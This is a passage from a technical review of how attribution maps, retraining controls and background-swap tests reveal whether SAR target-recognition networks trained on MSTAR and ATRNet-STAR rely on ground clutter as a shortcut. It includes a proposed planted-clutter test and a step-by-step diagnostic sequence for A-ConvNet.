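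Clark and colleagues then divided the average size of the attribution per watermark pixel by the average over the whole image. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels get twice the average importance. The table gives the results for test images of cats with the watermark. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and ε and αβ are two of its rules for splitting the score.

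| Watermark in training | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Equally on both | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Never | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

The watermark had the most importance in the attribution maps of networks trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, scored 1.79 on the same images, and the raw pixel values scored 1.40. Across all three settings, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the measure, depending on the method. Between the first two settings, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

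A second experiment on 30,000 photographs is closer to the SAR problem, because it changed the lightness of whole images. Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal images and lightened half the vehicle images. Networks trained on these images had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class. The researchers stored each image as separate hue, lightness and saturation values and measured the share of importance given to lightness. With four of the five methods, this share rose for bright test images and fell for dark ones, whatever the network had learned. Only deconvolution behaved as hoped, giving lightness slightly more importance for both darkened and brightened images, and only in networks trained with the shortcut.

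Clark and colleagues also reversed the number scale of the watermark images, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The images contained the same information and the networks classified them equally well, but GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the two kinds of network trained on images with watermarks. This fits the derivation for black baselines, in which pixels with values near zero get almost no credit. SAR researchers could easily repeat the test by training a network on inverted chips, in which the shadow has the highest values. If the shadow's share of the map rises sharply while accuracy stays the same, the original map reflected the number scale.

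#### What the watermark result establishes

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends far more on salience, meaning how much a feature stands out, than on what the network has learned. The evidence gives good support to the narrower conclusion that a feature can't be shown to be a learned shortcut just because an attribution map gives it high importance.

The maps may still have been faithful. AUROC for the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.85 when watermarks appeared, so the unfamiliar mark evidently disturbed their output, and a faithful map should show that. A network from the second setting may also have used the watermark in order to subtract it from the image of the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues judged the maps by whether the feature was informative about the class, which is a stricter standard than whether the maps matched what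 the output depends on. Comparing each map with the change in score caused by adding the watermark would have tested faithfulness separately.

The experiments also used only simple convolutional networks and the methods' default settings. They did not include class activation maps, LIME or occlusion, so the result may not hold for them.

### Pooling maps over a whole dataset

A single map may be too noisy to reveal a weak cue, but a small bias that recurs across thousands of images could be measurable. Three recent methods combine maps from many images, and their results are more favourable to attribution.

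#### Segment attribution tables

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, add up maps by the names of objects and parts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate an attribution map for each image.
2. Use a segmentation model to outline named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark".
3. Average the attribution inside each part, then drop the sign.
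4. Rank the parts within each image and average the ranks over the dataset.

One test of the method used photographs of horses and zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra images. Several networks trained on different proportions of watermarked zebras, and all were tested on the same set of images, all of which were watermarked. The watermark ranked clearly among the most influential parts once at least 15% of the training zebras carried it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 25%, so the ranking revealed the shortcut before it reduced accuracy much. Above 25%, the difference in accuracy between clean and watermarked test images grew from 3.6 percentage points to 50.

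Every network was tested on the same images, so the watermark's visibility cannot explain why its rank rose with its frequency in training. This rise seems to conflict with Clark's finding that training hardly mattered. One likely reason for the difference is that the horse-and-zebra watermark appeared on only one class, while Clark's also appeared on 20% of the cats. The order of the calculation may also matter. Hinns and Martens average the values in each segment before dropping the sign, so positive and negative noise cancels out. Clark and colleagues drop the sign for each pixel first, so noise around any sharp edge counts as importance.

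The segmentation model in the watermark test was instructed to look for a watermark, so this test also had a known signal. A second experiment used photographs of actions such as climbing and diving. In the training data, each action mostly took place in one typical setting. A network also trained on images of other settings gave more importance to the person, and generally less to rock and water, than a network trained on the typical images alone. The difference between the two networks was more informative than either table alone, because the background ranked high in both.

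#### OSCAR

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, build the comparison between networks into the method. OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations) needs three networks:

- the test network, which may have learned a shortcut;
- an attribute network, trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as a person's sex;
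- a reference network, trained on the original task with data in which the attribute and the class are roughly unrelated.

OSCAR divides every image into the same blocks and ranks the blocks by their average attribution. For each network, it then lists every block's median rank over the test set. If the test network has learned the shortcut, its list should resemble the attribute network's list more than would be expected just because both resemble the reference list.

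A partial correlation measures this. With r for the ordinary correlation between two lists, and T, A and R for the test, attribute and reference networks, it equals

ρ = (r(TA) − r(TR) r(AR)) / √[(1 − r(TR)²)(1 − r(AR)²)].

Suppose r(TR) is 0.8 and r(AR) is 0.5. If r(TA) is 0.4, the partial correlation is zero, because the reference network accounts for all of the resemblance. If r(TA) is 0.7, the partial correlation is about 0.58, which points to a shortcut. Mapping each block's contribution to the correlation then shows where the shortcut lies.

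Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in faces when nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. The partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97 for this task, between 0.76 and 0.92 for a lung condition linked to sex in chest X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. When the training data included more images that broke the link, the values fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

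OSCAR tests significance by shuffling the blocks as if each were independent. But a Grad-CAM map from a standard ResNet50 has only 7 by 7 cells for these 224-pixel images, so neighbouring blocks share much of the same information. The test therefore underestimates how likely chance agreement is, which makes the statistical evidence easy to overstate.

An intervention gives better evidence that the method found something the networks used. Achara and colleagues weakened the features in the suspected shortcut areas and strengthened those in task-related areas. For one face network, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 21% to 75%, whereas moving the same weights to random places left it at 21% on average. A second face network improved from 17% to 38%. On the chest X-rays, where the cue seems to spread over much of the image, accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from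 35% to 33% in the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that the lung condition's varying position also limited the benefit.

#### Several shortcut groups in one dataset

A list averaged over the dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates OSCAR's correlations separately for each image. Each image gets one map of the blocks that support the resemblance to the attribute network and another for the resemblance to the reference network. A grouping algorithm then looks for recurring patterns, usually eight, in these pairs of maps.

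The groups helped locate errors. The researchers estimated an error rate for each group on half the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. In all five datasets, the riskiest 20% of the ranked images contained well over 20% of the errors. In one group of face images, the ten most typical examples were mostly blond men, and the network misclassified nine of them.

One of the datasets, Waterbirds, resembles the SAR problem because its images are made by pasting birds onto pictures of land or water. In the biased training set, 98% of each kind of bird had the matching background. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 24 percentage points for a ResNet50 and 42 for a vision transformer, compared with 3 and 6 for reference networks. The task maps concentrated near the centre, where the birds are, while the shortcut maps were more spread out.

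Masking the strongest shortcut blocks in Waterbirds largely preserved overall accuracy but widened the gap between groups. The masks covered 12.5% of each image, so most of the land or water remained visible. MSTAR's clutter is similarly redundant. Masking the task blocks did more harm than masking random blocks in nearly every case, which suggests the task maps at least marked evidence the networks needed.

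### Applying the results to radar chips

Unlike a doctor who is handed an unfamiliar network, a SAR researcher knows in advance that the suspect region is the clutter, which SARbake masks outline. The task is therefore to confirm a suspicion, which is where maps did best in Adebayo's experiments. However, the cue within the clutter is a faint difference in brightness or texture across the whole background, so it resembles the blur more than the tag.

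Knowing the region also doesn't prevent false alarms. Because clutter fills most of a chip, a clutter share of 40% means little without the share the same method gives for a network that ignores the clutter. Segment tables would have the opposite problem on these chips, because averaging per pixel makes a large, faint region look unimportant. Both totals and averages are worth reporting, along with the values for a comparison network.

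Clark's watermark was brighter than its surroundings, and this salience inflated the importance attributed to the suspected shortcut. On MSTAR's radar chips, the suspected shortcut is dim and the vehicle is bright, so the same bias favours the vehicle. Substantial per-pixel attribution to the ground is therefore more informative than attribution to the vehicle, except in class activation maps, whose cells are large.

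OSCAR would suit SAR chips because the vehicle and its shadow stay in roughly the same places. However, MSTAR's background correlation leaves too few counterexamples to train the reference network. ATRNet-STAR avoids this problem because its vehicle types recur in different scenes. A researcher could train the test network on chips where the scene predicts the vehicle type, train the reference network on chips with balanced scenes, and train the attribute network to recognise the scene.

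### A planted-clutter test

A direct test would plant a cue in the clutter of SAR chips and check which methods find it. Peng's replacement clutter and Li's re-weighting formula already supply much of the material. The test could run as follows:

1. Cut out each vehicle and its shadow with a small margin and paste them onto randomly chosen ground, so that the original link between ground and vehicle type disappears. Treat all types alike, so that the seams carry no information about the ground.
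2. Choose one vehicle type and plant a cue in its clutter. Use a bright point near the edge in one version, a 3 dB change in average brightness in another, and a change in texture with the same average brightness in a third.
3. Train several networks with the cue on the chosen type only, several with the cue equally common on all types, and several without it.
4. Add the cue to test chips of the other nine types and count how many switch to the chosen type.
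5. Make maps of identical chips for all the networks and compare the clutter's share of the attribution.

The fourth step is to compute Adebayo's spurious score, the share of chips initially assigned to other types that switch to the cue's type when the cue is added. If a network initially assigns 900 chips to other types, it counts as relying on the cue when more than 765 switch, and as normal when fewer than 90 do. Without this step, a blank map could mean either that the method missed the shortcut or that the network never learned it.

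The bright point is a control, because a method that misses it is unlikely to find the texture. The networks trained with the cue equally often on all target types give the false-alarm rate. Treating the raw chip as an attribution map shows how much of the result comes from brightness alone.

The test should also include Shapley values and region masking, although choosing what to fill the removed regions with remains a problem for both. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes a partial solution. It uses artificial birds made of separate parts and measures a part's true importance as the change in output when that part is removed. The training data includes images with missing parts, so the network is already familiar with such images. In the black-and-white silhouettes, zero means empty background,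 so a zero baseline is more appropriate there than for a radar shadow. The paper still reports significant limitations in the nine explanation methods tested on silhouettes, time series and tables.

Their measure of importance removes one part at a time, so it can miss redundant cues. A planted-clutter test can avoid this by training some networks on chips in which either the vehicle or the planted clutter alone is enough to identify the vehicle type, then removing the two separately and together.

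A method would pass if the share of attribution it places on clutter reliably separated networks that use the cue from those that do not, for brightness and texture as well as for the bright point. If it worked only for the bright point, a blank ground in its map of an ordinary MSTAR chip would not be evidence that the network ignores the ground.

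## Checking explanations by retraining and by changing the background

The researcher knows which cue the network learned in a planted-clutter test, but not in an ordinary MSTAR network, where a heatmap or masking result therefore needs an outside check. One option is the retraining control, which trains new networks on a single image region. Another is to test whether the existing network's predictions change when the vehicles stand on different ground.

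### Four inputs, four networks

Shaya ran retraining controls on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR with ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network that had already learned from photographs. Each of four inputs got its own network:

- Full chip: the whole image.
- Background only: a square centred on the vehicle is black.
- Target only: everything outside the square is black.
- Mask position only: the network sees no radar image, just a map of which pixels the background-only version leaves visible.

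The training and test chips are masked in the same way, so the black areas in the test chips also appear in training. The square is the same size on every chip of a dataset, so only its position could help identify the target. This is possible on ATRNet-STAR, where the square follows vehicles that are not always central, and the mask-position network measures the effect. MSTAR does not need this control because its vehicles are at the centre.

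Before training, Shaya stretched each chip's contrast between the 1st and 99th percentiles of brightness, calculated from only the visible pixels. If the percentiles came from the whole chip, a bright vehicle under the mask would still affect how bright the ground looks.

This scaling removes differences in overall brightness, so ground that is twice as bright in one chip as in another looks the same after scaling if nothing else differs. A background-only network therefore has to rely on the texture of the ground and the spread of its brightness. A full-chip network can also compare the brightness of the ground with that of the vehicle, which Li and colleagues measured as the signal-to-clutter ratio. The background-only scores therefore probably understate how much a full-chip network can use the ground.

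The results are averages of three training runs with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training.

| Dataset | Full chip | Background only | Target only | Mask position only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% (96-pixel square) | 98.5% (64-pixel square) | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% (80-pixel square) | 87.3% (80-pixel square) | 5.2% | 2.5% |

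On both datasets, a network can reach a high score when its input images don't show the vehicle. On ATRNet-STAR, the position of the square explains very little of that score. The full-chip score on this dataset is lower than the 96.0% that the dataset's creators report for a ConvNeXt, because Shaya limited the training data to 800 chips per vehicle type.

The five scenes in ATRNet-STAR did not weaken the link between ground and vehicle type, and the random split is a likely reason. Shaya notes that chips of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, and the official split scatters them over the training and test sets. A background-only network may therefore recognise a parking spot it saw in training from a few degrees away.

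"Target only" is also an inaccurate name, because a vehicle of 7 by 3 metres would fill only about an eighth of the 64-pixel square, leaving most of the visible area as nearby ground and shadow. Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2% with masks that follow the vehicle, which suggests that MSTAR networks can recognise vehicles without that ground, although such masks reveal the vehicle's outline.

### How far from the vehicle the signal reaches

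Multipath could explain a high background-only score, since it places some of the vehicle's echoes in the clutter region. If it did, accuracy should fall sharply as the black square grows to cover the area around the vehicle, but ConvNeXt's accuracy hardly fell. Shaya also trained a small network from scratch, which reached only 80.6% accuracy on full MSTAR chips, and tried more square sizes.

| Side of square (pixels) | Distance from centre to edge, at 0.2 m per pixel | Share of chip visible | ConvNeXt-Small | Small network |
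|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.8 m | 86% | – | 75.6% |
| 64 | 6.4 m | 75% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| 80 | 8.0 m | 61% | – | 64.0% |
| 96 | 9.6 m | 44% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| 112 | 11.2 m | 23% | – | 39.9% |

ConvNeXt lost 1.6 points when the square grew from 64 to 96 pixels, about as much as the variation between training runs. An echo from the vehicle would have to take a long detour to appear outside the larger square. The radar places an echo one metre too far away for every two metres of extra path. If the far side of a vehicle is 1.5 metres from the centre, its echo needs about 16 metres of extra path to appear 9.6 metres from the centre. That would take several bounces, each of which weakens the pulse. Multipath also only delays echoes, so it can affect only the side of the frame farther from the radar.

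The small network lost 6.6 points at the same step, so the near-equality does not hold for every network. Its losses shrink with distance at first, from 7.2 points to 4.4 and then 2.2. This suggests some of the evidence it uses is close to the vehicle, perhaps in the shadow, in multipath echoes, or in the ends of long vehicles that stick out of the smallest square. But the largest loss, 21.9 points, comes at the last step, far from any vehicle, when the visible ground shrinks by almost half. Multipath is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the background signal in either network.

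The shadow is harder to exclude, because a tall vehicle's shadow is more than 9 metres long at 15 degrees and its tip may reach the far side of the 96-pixel frame. Training a network only on the strip of ground between the vehicle and the radar would settle whether the background alone can identify the target, because neither shadow nor multipath falls there. Nobody seems to have published this test.

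### Why 33% and 97% are compatible

Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole chips, and its accuracy fell to 33% when they hid the clutter. Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2% with the target alone, even though this left less of the image visible than in Belloni's test. Their network was trained on target-only chips, so it learned to classify targets without the ground, whereas Belloni's network was still using rules learned with the ground visible.

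In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much retraining can matter by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that scored 76.7% on intact photographs fell to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Both tests removed the same amount of information, so at least 63 of the 76 points lost without retraining had some other cause.

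The same subtraction gives a rough result for MSTAR. Retraining on the target alone lowers accuracy by about one point, so missing information can explain very little of the 65 points that Belloni's network lost. The rest of the loss comes from both a learned dependence on the ground and the effect of the black fill, but neither experiment can show how much each contributes.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction for Shapley values, arguing that the right way to fill in missing features depends on whether the Shapley values should describe the model or the data. In these terms, masking without retraining describes the model, although the fill is its weak point, and retraining describes the data.

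#### Retraining as a test of heatmaps

Hooker and colleagues built retraining into a test of attribution maps called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks on the altered images and average their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with a random ranking and with a simple edge filter.

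Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should lower the retrained network's accuracy more than removing pixels ranked at random. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy copies of a gradient map, did far better.

ROAR would work badly on MSTAR because the target and the ground duplicate each other's information. Suppose a network relies entirely on the ground and its attribution map correctly marks all of it. Removing those pixels leaves the vehicle, so the retrained networks would still score about 98% and the correct map would appear worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are gone, and that the retrained networks are not the network whose map is being tested.

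Another problem is that a vehicle-shaped hole can reveal the vehicle type to the retrained network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. On SAR chips, this bias would favour class activation maps over pixel-level methods, even if the pixel-level methods were more faithful. Both problems could affect the retraining scores that Cui and colleagues report for their SCC-CAM maps.

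### What a retrained network cannot show

Shaya's 73.3% shows that MSTAR's ground contains cues to the target class, but not that a network given the full chip uses them. A network that sees only the ground must rely on whatever cues are there, including faint ones it would not use if the vehicle were visible.

Experiments on photographs show that a background can hold plenty of information even when a network can use very little of it without the object. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) sorted photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone were right about 40% to 50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. But networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of complete photographs, were right only 12% to 21% of the time when given just the backgrounds.

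Networks also learn some cues more readily than others. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three kinds of network on images in which several cues predicted the class equally well. All three showed a similar order of preference, with colour ranking high. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network relied more on a low-level cue than a high-level one when both were always present. It began to use the high-level cue as well once the low-level one became unreliable. Clutter brightness is a very low-level cue, so these results make it likely that an MSTAR network will use it, but they cannot show how much a particular network does.

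Retraining can also miss a cue that the full-chip network uses, such as the contrast between vehicle and ground, which exists only when both are visible. The background-only input removes this contrast, and the target-only input keeps only the contrast with the ground near the vehicle. A network could therefore depend heavily on this cue without either control showing it.

These limits apply to Shaya's comparison with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images by reconstructing hidden parts of them. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt. On full chips, the two networks scored almost the same. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more, and suggests that pretraining taught it the texture of terrain. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that SARATR-X extracts more from the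 background when it has nothing else. Determining whether the full-chip version depends on the background more than ConvNeXt does would require testing the full-chip network itself.

### Moving the vehicle to other ground

A background-swap test keeps the trained network and the vehicle's pixels but replaces the ground. It resembles masking, but the fill is real radar clutter, so the chips stay closer to the network's training data.

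Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, are the source of the often-repeated figure that accuracy on MSTAR falls to between 50% and 60% when the background is swapped. They used SARbake masks to keep the target and shadow, and replaced the rest with ground from the clutter scenes recorded during the MSTAR collection. They chose 175 pieces of ground from these scenes, which include grass, trees, roads, car parks and small buildings, and kept separate pools for training and testing. The test covered five vehicle types, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

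| Network | Original chips | New ground in test chips only | New ground in training and test chips | Same, with two versions of each training chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPL | 98.1% | 38.6% | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| ResNet18 | 99.8% | 55.2% | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| A-ConvNet | 99.0% | 54.2% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| Heiligers' network | 98.4% | 54.7% | 87.1% | 92.5% |

The figure of 50% to 60% fits three of the networks but leaves out SMPL, a small one, which fell to 38.6%. It also looks milder than it is, because one answer in five is right by chance. A simple correction is

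(accuracy − guessing) / (100% − guessing).

For A-ConvNet, this gives 43%. Peng and colleagues tested the same design on ten vehicle types and found an accuracy of 50.3% on real ground from elsewhere, or 45% after the correction. The two experiments used different crops and selections of ground, so the close agreement is partly luck, but both show that the network depends heavily on the background.

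The networks recovered after retraining, which shows that the altered chips still contain enough information to identify the vehicle. The networks had therefore failed because the rules they had learned did not carry over to these chips, not because the swap had damaged the vehicle's echoes.

#### Separating the ground from the pasting

Some of the accuracy lost after a background swap may come from changes other than breaking the link between ground and vehicle type. The swap leaves a seam around the vehicle and its shadow, removes any multipath echoes that lay in the clutter, and may add a tree or building that interferes with recognition.

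Xiao and colleagues controlled for this by pasting each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, and separately onto one from a random class. Both versions have seams, but only the random one breaks the link between background and class. Their most accurate network trained on their own larger dataset scored 97.6% on the original photographs, 91.0% with same-class backgrounds and 78.0% with random ones. Pasting therefore lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and losing the class cue lowered it by another 13.0.

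Neither Geng nor Peng reports a same-class control. On MSTAR, this control would place a T72 on the ground from another T72 chip, with the hole left by the other tank filled in from the surrounding grass. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the seams from pasting could not explain the accuracy losses on new ground.

Placing the T72 on ground from a ZSU chip would reveal even more. A network that uses the ground should often classify the vehicle as a ZSU, while one that is merely disturbed by the change should make other kinds of errors. Ground from neutral scenes cannot distinguish these cases because it belongs to no vehicle type.

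An experiment with a known cue gives some confidence in tests of this kind. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) added noise to MSTAR's clutter and left the centre of each chip unchanged. A model trained on these chips scored 99.86% on test chips with the noise but 82.18% on clean ones, so changing only the background exposed the shortcut. The second score also shows that the model had learned a good deal about the vehicles, which the first could not show.

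#### Brightness without new ground

Changing an image's brightness adds no foreign texture or objects. In one of Geng's experiments, a ResNet18 scored 97.2% on MSTAR images in the ready-made format that many researchers download, but 65.3% on test images made from the raw data with balanced contrast. Geng and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate bright ground with the BRDM2. This is plausible, but the new conversion also changed the vehicles' echoes. The balanced images may also have been harder to classify, since networks trained and tested on them averaged 88.5%.

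Peng's 3 dB test has fewer confounds because it changes only the clutter's brightness and leaves every vehicle on its original grass. All six networks still lost more than 23 points.

### A real change of scene

Replacing the background in an image cannot reproduce one effect of moving the vehicle to different ground. Part of the radar pulse bounces between the vehicle and the ground, so changing the ground also changes the vehicle's own echoes. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) estimated this effect using simulated counterparts of the MSTAR test chips. Networks trained on one kind of ground averaged 93.0% accuracy on the same kind and about 3.7 points less on others. Training on several kinds of ground removed this loss.

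ATRNet-STAR's scene test includes this effect, because each vehicle really stood on the new ground. Shaya repeated the four controls on this test, training on sandstone and bare soil and testing on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| Input | New chips from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
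| Mask position only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

On new scenes, the background-only score is less than two points above what can be achieved from the position of the square alone, so what the network had learned about the ground was almost useless there. Hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 points, with gains in all three new scenes. Doing the same for SARATR-X raised its accuracy by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%.

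Shaya concludes that the background misleads the network on new scenes. The network may have learned to use the background as a shortcut, which now points to the wrong vehicle, or the busier surroundings may reduce the accuracy of any network that takes them as input. The target-only network avoids both problems, so comparing it with the full-chip network doesn't show which one is responsible. It would help to test the full-chip network on the vehicles from the new scenes with the old sandstone pasted around them, because this removes the busier surroundings without changing the network.

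The background outside the square also explains only a small part of the loss in new scenes. The target-only network still lost 64 points between the old scenes and the new ones, compared with 74 for the full-chip network. Some of this loss may come from ground inside the square, which is 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle's box is 45. Altered echoes from the vehicle may also contribute, although their simulated effect was much smaller. Because of such effects, a network that passes every background test on MSTAR could still fail in a new place.

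### A diagnostic sequence for A-ConvNet

A-ConvNet is a good example because several groups have tested it on MSTAR. Suppose a laboratory has Peng's version, which scores 97.9% on chips cropped to 88 by 88 pixels, and wants to know whether it relies on the vehicles or on the fields around them.

1. Train new copies on the background only and on the target only, with a square of fixed size. If the background-only copy could do no better than guess, the ground alone would be an unlikely shortcut, although its contrast with the vehicle could still be one. MSTAR does not allow this conclusion, since even Shaya's small network reached 61.8% on a frame of ground. The target-only copy shows whether a network could manage without most of the ground.

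2. Return to the original network and replace the ground in the test chips with neutral ground. Peng's result was a loss of 47.6 points, so of every 1,000 test chips, at least 476 changed from right to wrong. This rules out a network that ignores everything outside the vehicle and its shadow, unless the pasting itself did the damage.

3. Paste in ground from the same vehicle type, then from other types. Suppose the scores were 92% and 48%. Pasting would then account for about 6 points and the link between ground and vehicle type for 44. If both scores were near 50%, the test would say little about a shortcut, and the laboratory would need a better way of pasting.

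4. Change only the brightness of the clutter. In Peng's 3 dB test, A-ConvNet fell to 65.8% on darker ground and 47.1% on brighter ground, which rules out texture as the only cue from the ground. The laboratory should also record which wrong answers the network gives, in a confusion matrix. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, treats this table as a primary measure alongside accuracy. If the network uses the brightness ratio, darker ground should push its answers towards types with a high ratio, such as the ZSU, and brighter ground towards the BTR70. A single default answer in both cases would point to a general disturbance instead.

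5. Replace only the strip of ground on the radar's side of the vehicle, leaving a margin for layover. Multipath and shadow do not fall there, so a loss of accuracy would have to come from the ground or from the pasting, which the same-type swap measures. If nothing changed, the network might still use ground elsewhere in the chip, because the rest of the field would supply the same cue.

6. Make heatmaps of chips that changed from right to wrong, and of others that did not. By now the laboratory knows that the network depends on the ground, and a map can suggest where to look next. It might mark a bright point that recurs beside every T62, for instance, which an average over the whole clutter region would hide. Covering that point with nearby grass would then show whether it matters.

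Heatmaps can also help to check whether a change in training has worked. Peng and colleagues made guided backpropagation maps for A-ConvNet before and after the special training that reduced its reliance on clutter. Before this training, the maps included the clutter and changed when the ground did, but afterwards they stayed on the vehicle. This matches the swap test, in which the specially trained network lost only 0.9 points. The maps alone would have been weak evidence, since guided backpropagation depends little on the layers closest to the output.

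If an attribution map and a swap test disagree about whether a network uses the ground, the swap test should carry more weight, provided the same-type control has ruled out damage from pasting. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, calculate associations relative to a chosen reference. These associations predict the effect of a real change only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Panati and colleagues relied on such maps, along with LIME and SHAP, to conclude that clutter plays no role. Running their network on chips with new ground would test that conclusion directly, without retraining.
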